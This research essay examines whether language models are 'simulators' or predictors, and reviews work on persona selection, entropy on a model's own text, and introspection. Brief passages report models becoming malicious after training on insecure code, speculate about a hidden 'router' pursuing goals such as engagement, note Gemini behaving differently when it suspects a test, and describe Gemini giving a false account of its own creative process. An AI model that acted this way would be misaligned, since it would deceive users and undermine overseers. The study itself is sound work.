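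A commenter on *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame* replied that they had always taken "simulator" to mean a distribution over possible worlds that narrows as the prompt gives more information. The essay's author agreed that this was the correct reading of janus, but said that it didn't match the usual meaning of "simulation" and apologised for making "such a narrow pedantic point". The commenter evhub, who had helped write a series of essays that used "predictor" instead, also thought the disagreement was mostly about terminology.

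The disagreement about mechanism matters for whether models can recognise properties of their own outputs. If GPT-4 could write a poem only by running a simulated poet, it would have no access to anything the poet failed to notice until another character took over. But if the network predicts the poem by whatever computation works, it can represent the fact that two lines rhyme even while writing for a poet who hasn't noticed.

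### A hash followed by its plaintext

Training on human writing doesn't necessarily limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, though the word "simulator" can also suggest that it does. An example from cryptography shows why it doesn't have to. A hash function turns any text (the plaintext) into a fixed-length string that looks random. SHA-256, a standard hash function, produces 256 bits in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a random plaintext from its hash.

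Suppose a web page lists pairs, each a hash followed by the random 128-bit plaintext it came from. The pairs were easy for the page's author to produce, because she chose each plaintext, computed its hash, and wrote the hash first. A model reading from left to right has to predict the plaintext from the hash. If it can't reverse the function, it can do no better than assign equal probability to all 2¹²⁸ possible plaintexts, so its surprisal is 128 bits.

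If the plaintext comes first, a model that can compute the hash function has 128 bits of surprise at the plaintext and none at the hash. If the hash comes first, a model that can't reverse the function has 256 bits of surprise at the hash, which it can't distinguish from random bits, and another 128 at the plaintext, for a total of 384. A predictor with unlimited computing power would have 128 bits of surprise in either order, because the pairs are the same.

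A programmer could easily imitate this author by producing pairs of the same kind, but a model would have to break the hash function to predict her page perfectly. Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to imitate. A paper's results section reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day. Perhaps nobody involved could have predicted these findings or events, but a model that can predict them gets a lower training penalty.

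Predicting mistakes also takes more than making them. Suppose a child adding 47 and 38 forgets to carry the one a fifth of the time and writes 75 instead of 85. The best prediction gives 85 a probability of 0.8 and 75 a probability of 0.2. When there are too many possible sums to memorise, a model can make predictions like this only by working out both the right answer and the answer without the carry. A child who writes 75 doesn't know that it is wrong, but the model has to represent the difference between the two answers, even if sampling then picks 75.

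This bears on why GPT-4 wrote rhymes it could recognise. When a model writes an error, it may be reproducing one that the kind of writer it is predicting would make, much as an actress can reproduce the slips of someone she knows well without being prone to them herself. The network could then already contain the correction, with no need for a second character to discover it.

But the hash example shows what the training penalty rewards, and a network may fall far short of that. If players of rock, paper, scissors could see each other's moves in advance, but only in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has learnt nothing about encryption. The hash example likewise rebuts a supposed limit on what a predictor could learn, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 represented its own rhymes as mistakes while writing them. The probe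 in *Physics of Language Models*, which often detected a mistaken step in a real network's internal state, is better evidence.

It is also unclear how much a model depends on the people it predicts. It might predict what a journalist will write by first working out what will happen in a news story. Or it might predict the steps of a person reasoning about the story and reach a good answer that way. One could compare the two by asking a model for the outcome directly and then asking it to predict a person thinking the story through. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from following human reasoning. The choice of character would then matter when a model is asked for a critique, since following a careful examiner's steps would help find faults that a direct prediction missed.

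### Good predictors that write badly

A language model can have a low training penalty and still write text unlike the text it learnt from, as ryan_greenblatt shows with a simple construction. It adds to a model a token that never appears in the training text. The new token has a probability of 1 per cent at every position until it appears, with the other probabilities scaled down to make room, and 100 per cent from then on. On the training text, the average penalty rises by only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits per token. But the chance that the model writes 1,000 tokens without producing the new one is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, about 0.004 per cent, so almost every long text it writes will contain the new token.

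The designer could replace the endless repetition after the new token with any behaviour, and the penalty on the training text would stay the same. Training for prediction constrains a model's behaviour much less after text that only a model would write than after the kind of text that people write.

He then uses a hash to show that a model could detect when it had reached this point. Suppose every training text begins with 30 tokens that are the hash of the next 30. A model writing such a text can produce 30 plausible tokens, but can't find 30 more that hash to them. After 60 tokens, it can compute the hash of the second part and see that it doesn't match the first. No training text contains such a mismatch, so it is evidence that the text came from a model.

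This imaginary model makes an error that it can't avoid but can then easily detect without any change of character, as in Jang's exchange with GPT-4. The likeness is limited, since it is easy to write a poem without rhymes, and people often write rhymed ones, so GPT-4's poem was not obviously a model's work. As evidence from real models, ryan_greenblatt points out that models writing at a temperature of 1 often get stuck in repetitive loops that would be extremely unlikely in human text, though he was not confident that this was the right explanation for the loops.

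### Whether the framing excludes anything

In a review of the simulator essay, janus accepted the common complaint that its claims were mostly obvious. Janus also called them mostly uncontroversial, and thought that people who found them controversial had mostly misunderstood them. The essay's contribution, on this account, was to point these things out to people who hadn't noticed them and to supply words for them. LessWrong, the forum where many of these discussions took place, asks its users to reassess old posts each year, and *The LessWrong 2022 Review* lists janus among its prize-winners for this review.

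How useful the term "simulator" was depends on what people believed before. Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and suggested that janus might have chosen a better word, but thought the critics had missed the point. Davis argued that language models did not fit the older categories of oracle and genie, and that it was surprising that prediction could copy intelligence from data at all. LawrenceC also defended "simulator", arguing that "prediction" can lead people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to minimise its training loss, while "simulator" separates the model from the characters it simulates, which may have goals.

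A more serious objection is that the view is unfalsifiable. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, explores many possible continuations of a game move by move. If anything that moves a state forward counts as a simulator, AlphaZero is one too, and calling it one does little to predict how it will play. The discussion of *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* includes a similar case, in which ChatGPT speaks as Spock from *Star Trek* about a film that doesn't exist. One might expect a simulated Spock to say he hadn't heard of it, but a commenter replied that ChatGPT could be simulating Spock in a world where the film is real. No answer can count against the view if its defenders can choose the simulated world after seeing what ChatGPT said.

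A fair reply about AlphaZero is that, given the first 20 moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, it will not continue in his style, because its training rewarded winning, whereas a model trained to predict games should. More generally, the simulator view offers a rule of thumb for base models, which is to work out what kind of process probably produced the text so far and expect the model to write what that process would write next. The rule makes testable predictions, and some fail. No base model will factor a very large number just because the text appears to come from someone who knows the factors. The rule also doesn't fit a model that combines more knowledge than any one person has.

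The essay *lenses metaphors and meaning* defends this looser use. It judges such descriptions by a system's outward behaviour and treats them as idealised types, which are useful partly because they make clear where each one applies and where it fails.

*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* (2026) tested one version of the claim by examining whether a post-trained model from Alibaba behaves as though it were predicting what the character "Qwen3" would do. The researchers trained the model further on synthetic documents stating that Qwen3 believes a claim that is false. If the model simply predicted its character, it should then act as though the claim were true. It did so to a moderate degree when the false belief was harmless, and much less when the belief would have harmed the user. When the researchers put the same information in the prompt instead, the model didn't adopt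 the belief at all.

This is hard to reconcile with a model that only predicts what its character would say, though it doesn't rule out some prediction of that kind. The moderate effect is also ambiguous, because training on documents that repeat a claim might teach a model the claim itself, whatever the documents say about who believes it.

### The puzzle without the word

If we drop the word "simulator" and say there was never a poet whose ignorance limited the model, we no longer have to explain how an ignorant poet became a competent critic. We still have to explain why GPT-4 wrote rhymes when told not to and why its verdict was then correct. A predictor does both by continuing text, so we still need the previous section's explanation that writing and judging are different predictions.

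A predictor gives an accurate critique only when an accurate judge is the likely next writer. Suppose the child has written 75 as the sum and the next line is the child checking the answer. Children who forget to carry often approve their own sums, so the best prediction may be "that's right", even if the network represents the correct answer as 85. If the next line is a teacher's mark, the best prediction is a cross. The critics' account therefore still needs characters, as something that the model must predict.

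This also separates what a model can detect from what it will report. On a strict reading of the simulator view, if an incompetent character fails to notice an error, that would suggest nothing available at that moment could have noticed it. On the predictor view, the network might represent the error and still write a denial. GPT-3.5's claim that its rhyming poem had no rhyme scheme could be such a case, or the model could have failed to detect the rhymes. We can't tell which from the transcript.

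The word "simulator" has led at least one person to a wrong conclusion about models' self-knowledge. Models sometimes describe a blog post as though they had read it when it is missing from the prompt. A supporter of the simulator view argued that a model could not be trained to distinguish this from describing a post that was in the prompt, because in both cases it simulates someone reading a page. But the network does different computations when it copies a quotation from its context than when it invents one, so training may well be able to use that difference.

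## The view that post-training teaches a model to recognise when it is speaking

Step 2 of the argument holds that human writing determines what counts as a fitting continuation. But Jang put his question to a post-trained model, and post-training changes what fits. Raters and automatic tests reward a reply in the Assistant's turn for being helpful or correct, whether or not any person would have written it. Among researchers who think this matters, some hold that post-training selects a character who tends to admit mistakes. Others make the stronger claim that the model comes to treat the Assistant's words as its own actions, and so responds to them differently from anyone else's.

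### Choosing the Assistant's character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend the milder position in *The Persona Selection Model*. They treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. The base model leaves open many possible Assistants, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Training on a reply gives more weight to the hypotheses about the Assistant that predicted it, and less to the others. The result is still a distribution over characters, so the conversation can shift it further.

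This gives a simple answer to the puzzle, which is that the Assistant would admit a mistake. Suppose a candid Assistant and a defensive one start out equally likely, and each training example in which the Assistant admits a fault is three times as likely to come from the candid one. Five such examples raise the odds on the candid Assistant to 243 to 1. If a defensive writer is eight times as likely as a candid one to produce a failed poem, the failure lowers the odds only to about 30 to 1. Real training doesn't follow Bayes' rule this neatly, but the example shows how step 4 could fail for the Assistant even if it held for a stranger on a web forum. This explanation doesn't require the model to know that it wrote the poem, because the chat format already attributes the poem to the Assistant.

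Much of the evidence concerns narrow training that changes a character broadly. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models went on to express a wish to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for the same insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain the difference by asking what sort of person would give each reply. Someone who slips a vulnerability into a stranger's program may be malicious, while someone who writes one on request is following instructions. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names also answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of American states as 38.

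Studies of models' internal states support the same conclusion. Researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. The model misbehaved more when they strengthened this feature and less when they weakened it. Another group found a direction in a model's internal state that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

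One reader objected that many of these results would have fitted the theory just as well if they had come out the other way. Careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so if training on insecure code had made the model merely careless, a supporter could have counted that as a success too. The defence is that the training code was too blatantly insecure to suggest ordinary carelessness, and that the theory requires only that malice become more common than it was before training. The objection is weaker for the bird names, since few people today use archaic ones. Still, predictions published before an experiment would support the theory better than explanations given afterwards.

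Marks and colleagues also discuss an odd case of self-correction. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its hidden notes. In its visible reply, it first said the sum was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised for the confusion. They attribute the wrong answer to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model was combining incompatible ideas of the Assistant, as someone who suspects a trick question and as someone who can add. If so, the same confused character produced both the mistake and the apology, even though the system already had the right answer. Jang's exchange with GPT-4 about the poem may have followed the same pattern, but GPT-4 had no hidden notes that could show it.

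### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and they describe a range of views. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters, and any goals belong to the characters. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional tentacled monster, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is that post-training builds a simple "router" that chooses which character appears. The router could pursue a goal that no single character has, such as keeping users engaged.

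They doubt that the available evidence settles the matter, but some of it counts against the idea that a post-trained model only predicts text. In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message offering it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability exercise, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a request for a program to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before giving the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The same preference appeared across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. A fair coin is equally likely to land either way, so the post-trained model predicted the user's next word poorly.

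One explanation they offer is leakage, in which the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes, including the lines it writes for other people. This would weaken the idea, from the discussion of mixtures, that a user can get an independent judge by asking the model to mark the poem as a strict examiner, because the examiner might share the Assistant's preferences and perhaps its blind spots.

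Post-training also adds features that the base model lacks. They made up under 1 per cent of features in one study, but they often concern behaviour such as refusing requests or responding to false information. A critic could use a feature for responding to false information. Nobody yet knows whether such features extend the Assistant's character or belong to something else the network has learnt.

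### A predictor that reads its own words

The persona selection model doesn't require the network to have a sense of self. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar had already argued for expecting one in *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* (April 2023). Their argument starts from active inference, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising its beliefs or by acting to make the prediction come true. If I expect to feel a cup in my hand and don't, I can give up the expectation or pick up the cup.

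A language model in training resembles the perceiving half of this system, with text as its sensory input. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that it also has the acting half, because its output changes the world of text. Its words end up on web pages, users carry out its plans, and people adopt its phrases. It mostly lacks a way to perceive the results, because developers train a new model only every year or so, on data in which its predecessor's influence is faint.

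*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) describes three ways this loop could tighten. A model's published output could enter its successor's training data. Developers could train later versions on users' conversations with earlier ones, or update a model continuously on its own outputs and the replies to them. Each would make a model more likely to form the concept of itself described earlier.

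They illustrate how acting helps with the example of a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. To find herself on the screens, she could look for someone with her hair colour, which requires knowing what she looks like, or she could wave a hand and see which figure waves. An ordinary language model would struggle to do this, because its own tokens enter the context in the same way as everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues compare the situation to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people can't tell their own actions from outside influence.

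This reasoning implies that a base model is under little pressure to learn to recognise itself. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a July 2023 essay, calls ordinary pre-training "consequence-blind". The training data exist before the model writes anything, so its output cannot affect what it has to predict. This no longer holds once the data include AI-written text.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* also makes an early claim of recognition, that larger models often recognise that they are generating text because what they write drifts away from their training text. ryan_greenblatt's hash example uses the same idea. One commenter doubted the claim and asked for examples. Another said that they had seen the same thing in a larger model but weren't allowed to share its outputs, so outsiders can't check them.

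Janus accepted most of this. In a reply to *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs*, janus wrote that they hadn't known of active inference when writing the simulator essay and had since merged the two ideas. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay of July 2026, goes further. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it, such as "I will grab that glass of water" but not "the sun will rise". A language model's next-token prediction qualifies almost trivially, since giving a word a high probability makes it likely to appear. On this definition, a system that accurately predicts its own behaviour is already acting, without any separate store of goals. The essay supports this mainly by interpreting how Google's Gemini behaves when it suspects a test. It doesn't measure whether a model responds differently to its own text.

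### Entropy on a model's own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) supply such measurements in *From Simulation to Enaction* and propose that post-training moves a model from simulation towards "enaction". A simulating model predicts a character from the outside, while an enacting model embodies the character, and its predictions reflect that its own internal states will determine what the character writes next. Lindsey also co-developed the persona selection model with two others.

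They give two reasons to expect the change. Post-training usually trains only the Assistant's turns, which makes the Assistant unlike every other character. It also often selects replies for success at a task or for people's approval, whereas pre-training rewarded only likelihood. If a model enacts the Assistant, its predictions should change when the context is on-policy text, meaning text it generated itself. The model should be more certain of what comes next, since random sampling would only add noise to its plans, and it should settle on a plan early.

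G. and Lindsey tested the first of these predictions by measuring entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Five post-trained models held conversations on 30 topics, with a small model playing the user, and all five had lower entropy in the Assistant's turns than in the user's. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, roughly equivalent to choosing among 1.02 and 5.7 equally likely words, respectively.

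That comparison can't isolate recognition, because chat replies differ from web pages in format and prose as well as in who wrote them. So G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work and what causes earthquakes. The models were Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it, DeepSeek-67B-Chat and Yi-1.5-34B-Chat. They then ran Llama on all the answers and recorded its entropy at every token, presenting each answer as the Assistant's turn, as the user's turn and as plain text with no chat format. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three cases, and the gap was largest in the Assistant's turn.

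The researchers had all five models read their own and one another's answers in the Assistant's turn, to check whether Llama just writes blander answers that any reader would find easy to continue. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were merely bland, all five would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. If each model had been equally likely to have its lowest entropy on any of the five sets of answers, this result would have happened about once in 3,125 tries.

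The base version of Llama showed no such preference when it read the same answers. This control is limited because the post-trained model wrote the answers, so the base model wasn't reading its own text. G. and Lindsey ran a better control with OLMo-3 32B, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They tested each version on its own answers, and the base model again showed essentially no gap between its own text and that of others.

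The gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, but only in the Assistant's turn. In the other two formats, this version had higher entropy on its own text than on other models' text. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trained the model on pairs of answers to favour the one people or graders preferred. The model then had lower entropy on its own text in every format. A final stage of reinforcement learning, with rewards that a program can check, widened the gap modestly, mostly outside the Assistant's turn.

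This order is a problem for the argument from active inference. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation were enough to produce the gap, though in both the network learns from fixed examples and never from the results of its own current outputs. The model therefore didn't need to act and then observe the consequences. G. and Lindsey call this surprising and don't fully explain it. They leave open whether reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could produce a different kind of recognition.

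The gap also grew with model size. It was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), increased through 8 and 30 billion, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. According to the paper's summary, a model's entropy on its own text is a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text, across model families and sizes. That is hard to reconcile with the near absence of a gap in the smallest models. The larger difference probably comes from comparisons that also change the role or the kind of text.

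The researchers also tested whether the effect is limited to the Assistant. They told all five models to speak as a pirate, and then as a scientist. Each model still had its lowest entropy on text from its own pirate or scientist. Llama also wrote and read as eight different characters, including the default Assistant. Its entropy was lowest when it read and wrote as the same character, and lowest of all when that character was the Assistant. The Assistant is therefore somewhat special, as the enaction claim predicts, but a model's own version of a pirate is also easier for it to continue than another model's.

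### How surprise changes confidence

To find out what lowers entropy on a model's own text, G. and Lindsey varied one token at a time. They took a fixed context, in which the model had entropy H, and appended a single token with surprise S. They then measured the entropy of the next prediction and repeated this with 20 tokens, from the model's favourite to much less likely ones. With ΔH for the change in entropy, the results roughly fitted a line:

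ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The first term compares the token's surprise with H, its expected value under the model's prediction. The number a measures how strongly an unexpected token changes the next prediction, and β is the change that occurs even when the token's surprise equals H.

Suppose, using invented values, that H is 1 nat, a is 0.4 and a token has 1.5 nats of surprise. If β is zero, the model's entropy rises by 20 per cent, to 1.2 nats. If β is −0.3, it falls by 10 per cent, to 0.9 nats, even though the token's surprise is greater than H.

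The measured value of a was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text and the post-trained model in a chat. But β was near zero in both web-text conditions and strongly negative in the chat. According to the paper, the chat measurements were taken at the start of the reply, so they don't show whether β stays strongly negative through a long answer.

The rule also explains how entropy changes as a model writes. At a temperature of 1, the average surprise of a sampled token equals the entropy, so the first term averages zero. The base model's entropy did stay roughly level at that temperature. At lower temperatures, the sampler favours the most likely tokens, so surprise stays below the entropy. In that case, the base model's entropy fell as the text went on.

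Another model's text usually has the opposite effect. Its word choices are slightly different, so the text is more surprising than the reading model's predictions implied, and those predictions become less certain. The gap between a model's own text and other models' text could therefore arise without the network representing authorship.

To look for these quantities inside Llama, the researchers sorted its internal states by the surprise of the token it had just read and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low surprise to high. Pushing the internal state towards the high end of the curve made the model's next predictions less certain, and pushing it towards the low end made them more certain. The model had an equally orderly representation of its own entropy, but steering along it hardly affected the output. Over a range of 0.93 nats, the output moved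 by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. So surprise helps to set the model's confidence, while the representation of entropy seems to reflect confidence without controlling it.

Both records also changed when the researchers kept the same post-trained model and chat format but replaced the Assistant's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The curves then lay in almost unrelated directions in the internal state. This is better evidence than entropy alone that the model distinguishes its own text from another's, since it shows that the network processes the two differently. It doesn't show that the distinction involves a self, because replies from a much smaller model also differ in style and quality.

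G. and Lindsey suggest that the whole effect may be a cascade. Post-training makes a model more confident in the Assistant's turns, so more of its own tokens are unsurprising, which makes it more confident still. But their rule requires surprise to be lower than the model expects, not just low. At a temperature of 1, that doesn't happen on average, however confident the model is. The cascade therefore needs either a lower temperature or the negative β, and the paper doesn't explain where the negative β comes from.

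### Committing to a topic

An enacting model should also settle early on what it will write. G. and Lindsey tested this with eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with the other seven asking for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They sampled 50 replies to each request from the post-trained Llama and from its base model, at a temperature of 1. For all eight requests, the post-trained model repeated its most common topic more often than the base model repeated its own, and it covered fewer topics.

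This makes the difference between choosing and improvising smaller than it looked in the game of twenty questions. If nearly every regenerated answer about food is about the same food, the model and the request have effectively fixed the topic before the first word, so a report of "what I was going to write about" could be accurate. But a strong habit would produce the same consistency without any act of choosing.

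The researchers then disrupted the expected topic with a prefill, which is text inserted at the start of the model's reply as if the model had written it. They first asked Llama to describe haggis and kept the opening words of its answer, "Haggis is". They used these words to start replies to both the haggis request and the open request about any food. The model continued each reply ten times, and they measured the entropy from the 6th to the 300th token. In all eight domains, the post-trained model was less certain when the prefill followed the open request. (One sentence in the paper reports the opposite, but the figure, section heading and abstract all support this result.) The base model was more certain in that condition, perhaps because "Haggis is" identifies which of many foods the text will discuss.

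The inserted words matched Llama's style and came from its own most probable answer to a closely related request, yet they still reduced its confidence when they didn't fit what it would have written there. Familiar prose alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, but an unexpected opening would. An answer to "Think of a food" that begins with a bare "Haggis is" skips the usual introduction and names an unusual dish, and the surprise rule predicts less certainty after both. The experiment fits a stored plan and an ordinary reaction to an improbable start about equally well. In a separate test, the model could also report that someone had prefilled its answer, through a different mechanism from the one that lowers entropy.

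### Recognition or a practised style

The main rival to enaction is the view that post-training gives a model a narrow, well-practised way of writing, and that the model is confident whenever it reads something in that style. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) supports this view with evidence that models trained on human feedback concentrate their probability on a smaller set of texts. They become better at predicting what they themselves write and worse at predicting arbitrary text, even after further training meant to restore the lost skill. The paper suggests that this trade-off helps a model plan long answers. Such a model would show low entropy on its own replies without distinguishing itself from others who write the same way.

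Low surprise could also explain the result of the pirate experiment. Few models get much practice as pirates, but a model's own pirate is still the version of a pirate to which it assigns the highest probability. A cleaner test would train a different model to imitate Llama until the two are hard to tell apart, and then have Llama read text from both. If Llama's entropy were equally low on the imitation, the practised-style explanation would be enough. G. and Lindsey didn't run this test, and they name familiar style as one possible route to recognition, along with the character's traits and a comparison with stored plans.

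Llama can't tell its own reply from an exact copy that an experimenter has pasted in, because the same tokens always give the same predictions. It can, however, detect whether a text is the sort of thing it would have written at that point. This is usually a good sign of authorship, but the enaction claim also requires the model to treat the text as its own action because of that sign. Higher confidence is consistent with this, but a skilled predictor would also be more confident on predictable text.

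Some of the experiments used only Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and all the models were well behind the frontier when the paper appeared. The requests were simple questions with one reply each. Today's assistants often spend hours alternating between their own text and material from web pages, files and programs. Asvin G. and Lindsey don't know how the effect behaves in this setting, where telling the two kinds of text apart would matter most.

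If models do react to text that isn't theirs, some earlier evidence needs re-examining. In the experiment on cascading errors, the experimenter wrote wrong answers into gpt-3.5-turbo's turns, so the model answered the next question after mistakes it hadn't made. It might have been more or less likely to get that question wrong if it had made ten such mistakes itself. G. and Lindsey similarly warn about using prefills to train or test models. They also suggest that the reaction could help defend against attackers who start a harmful reply and leave the model to finish it.

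A model can recognise a text as its own and still miss a fault in it. The rhyming couplets in GPT-4's poem were probable lines for GPT-4, so a signal that tracks surprise would have marked them as normal. Such a signal could help when sampling draws an unlikely word. A token with a probability of 0.01 carries 4.6 nats of surprise, and a model that records this has a clue that something went wrong. If the model assigned the mistake a high probability, there is no such clue, and the model has to read the poem and notice the rhymes.

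## The view that a model can consult its own internal states

A model can find the rhymes in a poem it wrote by reading the poem. Some researchers think it could also consult what it computed while writing them. They object to step 3 of the argument, that a model asked for a verdict has only the context to go on. The context is the network's only input, but the network computes a great many numbers from it and can use much of that work in later predictions.

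### How earlier states stay available

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. One part of a layer works on each token separately. Another part, called attention, lets a token collect information from itself and the tokens before it. The layer computes three shorter lists from each token's state: a query, a key and a value. Token i then receives

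Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ ∝ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where j runs over the tokens up to i, d is the length of a key, and the weights w sum to one. Tokens whose keys match the query get most of the weight, and their values supply most of the information.

*TokenGate* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the software stores every layer's keys and values in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Each new token reads from the cache and adds its own entries. The cache records what the network computed at each earlier position, but it isn't a memory of an event, since running the same tokens again would rebuild it almost exactly.

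Training a language model to predict the next token leads its state at each position to include a prediction. Suppose the text so far is "For breakfast I had some", and the model gives "toast" a probability of 0.5 and "gravel" 0.0001. If "gravel" comes next, its surprisal is 13.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for "toast". Attention at later positions can use the state at "some" to detect the mismatch. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) suggests that a single attention operation could make the comparison, with a query representing the word that came and a key representing the word the model had predicted.

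The comparison works the same way if a user or an experimenter inserted the word, because the prediction at "some" depends only on the tokens up to that point. A mismatch is informative because someone inserting text needn't follow the model's probabilities. A model sampling at a temperature of 1 would write "gravel" once in 10,000 tries. If one reply in 100 contains an insertion at this point, and an inserter would choose "gravel" one time in ten, then seeing "gravel" makes an insertion about ten times as likely as not. A match is only weak evidence that the model wrote the word, because the states give no sign of an insertion if someone inserts "toast".

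The keys and values at each layer come from the state that enters that layer, however, so a token can read only what was computed at earlier tokens in the layers below. *information flow in transformers* describes a trade-off in which the more processing a value needs, the higher the layer at which other tokens can first use it. In a network of 80 layers, a plan that takes 60 layers to form can affect only the last 20 layers at later positions. The exact probabilities are computed after the final layer, so later tokens can read only a nearly finished version of the prediction.

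A model could also ignore the stored prediction and work out again, from the words alone, what it would have written. Lindsey treats these two methods as ends of a range. They normally give the same answer, because the stored prediction is computed from the words. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the stored states without changing the words, as Lindsey did when he got some Claude models to accept inserted words as intended. *Latent Introspection* (2026) altered a model's states during one turn and removed the alteration before asking about it, so that the model could detect it only through the cache.

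This kind of comparison is useful to a text predictor, because an unlikely word is a clue to how predictable the following text will be. The record of surprise that Asvin G. and Lindsey found in Llama also exists in its base version, so post-training isn't needed to produce it. The idea is also compatible with the simulator view. janus has also written a post about how information flows through a transformer, and *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)* describes experiments in which researchers gave a model a summary of that post before asking about its states.

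### Definitions of introspection

The cache lets a model consult its earlier states, but a statement such as "I was thinking of the sea" may not depend on them. Researchers disagree about when such a statement counts as introspection.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from one's training data. Knowing that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't count, since many models can work it out, and neither does "I am GPT-4o", which probably comes from training data or the prompt. They train two models on examples of the first model's behaviour, then ask both what the first would do in new cases. If the first predicts better, as it did in their tests, it is presumably using something that the examples don't contain. They ask for a property of the answer, such as its second character, because a model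 asked for the answer could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply reply. The first model might succeed by working out its answer internally and reading the property off the result.

Lindsey calls this self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states. He requires a model's description of its state to meet four conditions:

- **Accuracy.** The description must be true.
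- **Grounding.** It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded.
- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through the model's own output. A model that infers from its strange earlier replies that someone has manipulated it fails this condition.
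- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it reports it.

Lindsey explains the last condition with an example. An experimenter stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", a normal way to answer, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the network may not have represented a thought about love until the sentence was complete. Lindsey therefore prefers to ask the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes".

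He acknowledges that this gives only indirect evidence. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts his four conditions and also claims only indirect evidence for the last. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) concedes that the reports it trains models to give translate an internal state directly into words, as an outside probe might. It proposes harder tasks, such as comparing two internal features.

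Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, use a less demanding definition of introspection. (Murray Shanahan also co-wrote the role-play paper.) They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They don't require access to the state or mechanism to be immediate or private. Their definition fits philosophical accounts in which people know their own minds largely by using the same methods they use to understand others.

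Comșa and Shanahan illustrate the definition with two cases. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. It wrote three rhyming couplets and described six steps, from brainstorming to revision. In the last step, it said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan consider a charitable reading, in which "choosing" a rhyme scheme might refer to the rhyme in the opening lines, which made later rhymes more likely. But they conclude that the case does not meet the definition, because the most likely explanation is that the model was imitating how people describe writing.

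The second case concerns temperature, a sampling setting that people don't have, so a model can't describe its own by imitating human self-descriptions. Asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually replied that it had no such setting. Comșa and Shanahan then had it write a sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding for love and answered "high". Its judgements were not always right, and Comșa and Shanahan offer the examples as a conceptual illustration, not a measure of accuracy. They accept the case as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn led to the model's report.

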